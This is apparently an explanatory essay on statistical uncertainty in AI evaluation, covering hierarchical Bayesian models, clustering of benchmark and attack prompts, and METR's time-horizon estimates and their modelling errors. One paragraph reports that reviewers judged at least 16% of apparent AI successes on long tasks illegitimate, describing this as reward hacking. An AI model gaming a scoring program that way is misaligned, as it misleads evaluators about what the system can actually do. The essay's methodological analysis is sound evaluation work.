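*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, compares naive intervals, an item bootstrap, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. The methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, while the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to it.

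Stability helps someone who can do only a few runs, but it doesn't guarantee coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true value. A method that always returned an effect of zero would be perfectly stable, whatever the true effect. Priors and partial pooling make an estimate more stable by pulling it towards a central value, so if that value is wrong, the estimate will be stable but wrong. Variation in the cluster bootstrap's estimates isn't necessarily a fault, because scores from small samples do vary. A coverage test on small subsets of whole tasks would show which method gives valid intervals.

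### Priors with few clusters

With only two clusters, the prior largely determines the estimated spread between them. In the first HiBayES example, the prior for the spread between domains is half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Under this prior, the domains' success rates would typically be within a few percentage points of each other. The observed rates of 47% and 84% differ by 1.8 in log-odds, which without the prior would imply a standard deviation of about 1.3.

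In a rough calculation, the most probable spread is about 0.35 with the published prior and about 0.9 with a prior ten times as wide. The wider prior also makes the interval for overall performance more than twice as wide. The two domain estimates hardly change, because each is based on over a thousand questions.

Flat priors can also bias estimates. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) ran two small language models 25 times on each of a set of attack prompts. In one test, the observed attack success rate was 4%. Their baseline analysis, which gave each prompt its own success rate with a separate uniform prior, raised the estimate to 7%. For one model, the interval was 6% to 9%, which excludes the observed rate. Each uniform prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure, so 1 success in 25 becomes 2 in 27. Across many prompts,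 these small additions all shift the estimate in the same direction. Modeling the prompts' success rates with a common distribution estimated from the data would avoid most of this bias.

### When nobody knows the clusters

Llewellyn and colleagues' main method is for benchmarks without cluster labels. It converts each prompt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar prompts, and treats the number of groups as unknown. All prompts in a group share one success rate, and the overall score is the plain average of these rates. By their count, treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

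The results for one attack on the model Mamba-2.8B show how far the answer depends on the assumed groups.

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 31% | 22% to 40% |
| Groups by meaning | 26% | 24% to 28% |
| Groups by shared words | 25% | 25% to 26% |
| Groups labelled by people | 20% | 20% to 20% |

The grouped intervals are far narrower than the naive one, even though the method finds fewer independent samples, because they describe only the groups in this benchmark. They include run noise and some uncertainty about the grouping, but no variation between groups. Even for these groups, the intervals can't all contain the true value, since the last one doesn't overlap the others.

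Grouping improved predictions for held-out prompts, lowering average errors by 4% to 73%, so similar prompts tend to have similar success rates. But good predictions don't guarantee a valid interval for the overall score, and this model would have to include a distribution of group rates to support a claim about new kinds of attack.

### Official guidance and checks

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) endorses mixed models as one promising approach but does not require them. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. For accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark, the mixed model gave scores similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. NIST's condition is that the mixed model be "well specified", which matters because a misspecified one can also give narrow intervals.

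The fitted model can also help evaluators allocate a budget and find possible labeling errors. The AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to any single question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but the table problems varied more in difficulty. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore gain more from new questions on the table task, and relatively more from repeated runs on the logic task. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty of a question had little relation to the difficulty its writer had assigned, which could point to faulty labels.

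The computation also needs checking, because most hierarchical models have no exact solution and software instead samples from the posterior using several chains of random steps. The chains should agree, as indicated by an R̂ statistic very close to 1, and the software should report no divergences, which are steps where the calculation broke down. Luettgau and colleagues run four chains with at least 2,000 retained steps each.

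Passing these checks means only that the software has fitted the chosen model correctly. To test the model itself, the analyst can simulate datasets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one, for example by counting the clusters in which every item passes. If the real data contain 40 such clusters and the simulated datasets rarely contain more than 15, the model has the wrong distribution of cluster rates. Simulating from the prior alone, before fitting, catches priors that imply absurd results. With few clusters, comparing simulated and real data has little power to reveal a wrong distribution, so the analyst should also refit the model with a much wider prior on the spread between clusters and report both intervals if they differ.

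## Intervals for fitted quantities: METR's time horizons

Some headline numbers come from a fitted curve instead of an average, so their intervals depend on the shape of the curve as well as the sample of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a well-known example, METR's time horizon. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the system succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the system works on the tasks.

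### From task results to a horizon

METR's suite Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They form 79 families of similar tasks and take humans from about a second to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If it has no usable human time for a task, an expert estimates one. An AI system usually attempts each task six to eight times.

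METR then fits a logistic curve to each system's results. Alexander Barry sets out the method in a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve then predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks.

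Large families get less weight per task. In a family of k tasks, each task counts 1/√k, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between averaging over tasks and averaging over families, and the resulting horizon doesn't exactly describe either a randomly drawn task or a randomly drawn family. The weights affect the estimate, but they don't account for the correlation between tasks in a family. The bootstrap does that:

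1. Draw families at random with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, fit the curve and record h.
5. Repeat many times, and take the percentile interval of the recorded values.

The average family has only about three tasks, so steps 2 and 3 double count some of the noise, which probably makes the intervals somewhat too wide.

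### Why the interval is lopsided

In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa warned readers to take that interval literally in a January 2026 note for METR, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, and admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower one. Some asymmetry is expected because the fit uses the logarithm of task length, so errors multiply the horizon instead of adding to it. But for weaker systems, the ratio of the upper limit to the estimate is about the same as the ratio of the estimate to the lower limit. The next table uses the estimates METR (2026) published with Time Horizon 1.1, the interval in Kwa's note, and the interval for Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated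 AI capabilities (again)*.

| System | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106) | 1.0 | 8.5 min | 4.0 to 16.1 min | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 56 min | 28 to 94 min | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 138 min | 68 to 281 min | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 289 min | 109 to 1,225 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
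| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The interval's upper limit moves further above the estimate when a system's horizon gets close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. If many tasks are shorter than the horizon and many are longer, the data show where the success rate crosses 50%. If nearly all are shorter, the curve has to be extended from tasks the system usually completes, so the crossing point depends heavily on the curve's slope.

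If the data fixed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 70 minutes and left only the slope uncertain, a β of 0.6 would give a 50% horizon of 11.8 hours. Raising β by 0.2 would lower that horizon to 6.6 hours, while lowering β by 0.2 would raise it to 37 hours, so underestimating the slope changes the horizon much more than overestimating it by the same amount. Some resampled datasets leave out several of the long tasks that the system fails, which flattens the fitted curve and produces the very long horizons at the top of the interval. The upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation, because it is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

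Adding long tasks to the suite helps narrow the intervals. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from over four times the estimate to 2.3 times. When METR added Opus 4.6 about three weeks later, the gap between the upper limit and the estimate was wider again. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that lists its estimates, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

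In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should lower the intervals' upper limits for a while, but measuring how long humans take to complete them is harder.

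### What the bootstrap leaves out

Resampling measures sampling error, which is how much the horizon would change with other families, tasks and attempts of the same kind. It doesn't measure modelling error, because every resampled dataset is fitted with the same type of curve, weights and human times. If one of those is wrong, all the resampled horizons are wrong in much the same way, and the interval doesn't widen.

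On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that resampling could not have revealed, because it affected every fit. When choosing h and β, the software subtracted a penalty of β² from the measure of fit (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong systems, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, so the penalty had inflated it by about a fifth.

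Barry examined the other modelling choices, mostly for Opus 4.6, which was then the system closest to the end of the suite.

| Source of error | Does the bootstrap include it? | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the curve | No | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves |
| Noise in human times | No | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
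| Including public tasks | Partly | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, usually within 10% for others |

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Even a few such failures can make the whole fitted curve shallower and add hours to the 50% horizon. Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this made the system's results better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

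Barry also tried curves that allow for occasional failures and curves with no fixed formula. He compared them by leaving out one family at a time and predicting the system's results on it. A logistic curve with the same β for every system predicted best, so the data don't seem to support a separate slope for each system.

Human times are noisy too. By Barry's estimates, 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of 4. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When estimates are noisy, the highest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems.

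Barry estimated the size of this effect using simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX). He added artificial noise to the human times, recorded how the horizon changed as the noise grew, and extended that trend backwards to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the estimate by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The adjustment is very uncertain, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The adjusted results for four different curves were all between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The errors from noise and from curve shape therefore overlap, and subtracting both in full would count the shared part twice.

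Leaving out the public tasks, which are only about 15% of the total, reduces the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks. If that is right, the drop mostly reflects how much the estimate depends on a few tasks, which the bootstrap already accounts for. The bootstrap would not have corrected for training on the tasks, because it would have resampled the same inflated results.

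Resampling also doesn't correct scoring errors. Metavert cites a finding that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. This is usually called reward hacking, where a system satisfies the scoring program without doing the task properly.

Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates within the published intervals. This holds for each change by itself, but most of the changes lower the 50% horizon. Removing the public tasks and applying the noise adjustment together lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes (5.3 hours), which is at the interval's lower limit.

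Modelling errors will matter more as METR adds tasks. Suppose the 12-hour estimate is too high by the amount the noise adjustment suggests. If we treat the interval as symmetric on a log scale, the bias is about 0.7 standard errors, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 89% of the time. Four times as many tasks of the same kind would halve the width of the interval without reducing the bias, and coverage would fall to about 72%.

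Other corrections go the opposite way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took account of failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So it isn't clear that the published horizons are too long overall, but an interval that ignores these errors understates the uncertainty about the true horizon.

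### A curve with a flat stretch

The logistic model assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption in a reanalysis of METR's data on 26 AI systems. Their fullest model is

log-odds of success = α − βθ

θ = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

where α is the system's ability and θ is the task's difficulty for AI. The function f converts human time into difficulty. It can bend but never fall, and it is the same for every system. The family effect makes related tasks harder or easier together, which replaces METR's 1/√k weights. Nguyen and Fithian also let the success probability of each system on each task vary around the value that these equations give, as in a beta-binomial model.

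That last step is necessary because attempts at the same task are strongly correlated. If attempts were independent given the task's length, a system's attempts at a task should all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but in the data they do so in 83%. METR describes the same pattern for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system has an even chance on every task of that length.

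Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the correlation in Nguyen and Fithian's model applies to attempts at a task whose difficulty is already given. It is therefore different from the ρ of the design effect. Two attempts at a randomly chosen two-hour task are more strongly correlated, because they also share the task's difficulty. In an analysis Zhao cites, four attempts all succeed half the time at a task length 2.39 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If the attempts were independent, that length would be 5.3 times shorter with a β of 1 and about 16 times shorter with a β of 0.6. METR's bootstrap handles this correlation by resampling tasks.

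Nguyen and Fithian found that f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch also makes the horizon uncertain. On a logistic curve with a β of 0.6, success near the horizon falls by about 10 points with each doubling of task length, so a 5-point error in the success rate changes the horizon by a factor of 1.4. Where the curve is a third as steep, the same error changes it by a factor of 2.7. A method that forces a steeper line through the flat stretch gives too narrow an interval there.

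To test their models, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They compared the predictions with those of a logistic model with one shared slope, the version that did best in Barry's tests. Their models had better average scores on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For those systems, modelling error seems larger than the sampling error that the intervals describe.

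The reanalysis barely changes the curves for the strongest systems, and it does not show what happens beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that f could be flat or steep there, and a logistic curve would not show which.

### Comparing two systems

METR's intervals for two systems can overlap a lot even if the data can distinguish them. Critics complain that the intervals are too wide to separate systems that plainly differ in ability. On Time Horizon 1.1, for example, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes (74 to 201) and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes (117 to 480). But each interval shows how one system's horizon would change with a different set of tasks, and both systems attempted the same tasks. If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy for AI, both horizons are too long.

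As with any paired comparison, the analyst needs the uncertainty of the difference. METR computes each system's bootstrap separately, so the published intervals don't show how strongly the errors are correlated. A joint bootstrap would:

1. Draw one set of families and keep all their tasks.
2. Fit every system's curve to its own results on those tasks.
3. Record the ratio of the two horizons.
4. Repeat, and take the interval from the recorded ratios.

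The estimated ratio of GPT-5's time horizon to o3's is 1.8. If we derive standard errors from the published intervals and treat the errors as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.7 to 4.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it runs from 1.2 to 2.7, and GPT-5 is clearly ahead. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the correlation is above about 0.6. Anyone can estimate the correlation from METR's results for individual attempts, which are public.

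Kwa says only that the errors for relative comparisons are "a bit smaller", and considers it pointless to care whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Errors should be most strongly correlated between systems of similar ability. The estimate of a 4-minute horizon depends mostly on short tasks and the estimate of a 5-hour horizon on long ones, so their errors have less in common. But systems that far apart hardly need a careful comparison.

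A paired test can detect a difference between two conditions even when their intervals overlap, as happened when METR changed its evaluation software. METR ran five systems on the same tasks with its old platform, Vivaria, and a new one, Inspect. A paired test on the task scores found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on Vivaria, although the intervals for o3's horizon overlapped heavily. That horizon was 94 minutes on Vivaria (49 to 171) and 78 minutes on Inspect (39 to 150). The test treated tasks as independent, so accounting for clustering by family might weaken the result somewhat. METR notes that its bootstrap intervals are too wide for comparing the platforms, because they include variation from drawing new tasks and the tasks hadn't changed.

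A joint comparison also removes some modelling errors. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, both horizons double and their ratio stays the same. An error that affects only the longest tasks doesn't cancel, since it inflates the stronger system's horizon more.

### The trend over time

METR's best-known claim concerns how quickly time horizons double. METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. For systems released since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161). Metavert gives 129 days (104 to 158) after the regularisation fix.

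The doubling time is much more precise than any single horizon because the horizons cover such a wide range. They doubled 6.5 times between an early version of GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). If the last horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the number of doublings changes by one, or about 15%. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler's corrections shifted individual horizons considerably but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

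Shared errors can still make the slope uncertain if they differ between short and long tasks. Suppose the average horizons of six early systems and six recent ones are 6.5 doublings apart, and each system's horizon has a standard error of half a doubling. This corresponds to a 95% interval of about a factor of two in either direction. The error in that gap depends on how the individual errors are correlated.

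| Errors in the horizons | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin, as a share of 6.5 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Identical for all 12 systems | 0 | 0% |
| Independent | 0.29 doublings | 9% |
| Identical within each group, independent between groups | 0.71 doublings | 21% |

Assuming independence can therefore make the interval for a trend either too wide or too narrow. The case in the last row is the most worrying, because the horizon estimates for early systems depend on one set of tasks and those for recent systems on another. A joint bootstrap handles all three cases if the analyst refits both the horizons and the trend line on every resampled set of task families.

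It can't correct the human times, though. Kwa reports that his METR colleague Tom Cunningham is concerned that most of the long tasks have only estimated lengths, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Opus 4.5's was six doublings longer. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half as long, there would be five doublings over the same period, and the doubling time would be a fifth longer.

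The doubling time also changed when METR changed its tasks. For systems released since 2023, it was 165 days on the old suite, with an interval of 129 to 211 days, and 131 days on the new one. The new figure is just inside the old interval, but that interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks. A change this large is therefore more surprising than it would be between two suites with no tasks in common. METR also fitted the two trends to somewhat different sets of systems. It thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If so, the two doubling times describe different target populations of tasks, and part of the gap between them isn't sampling error.
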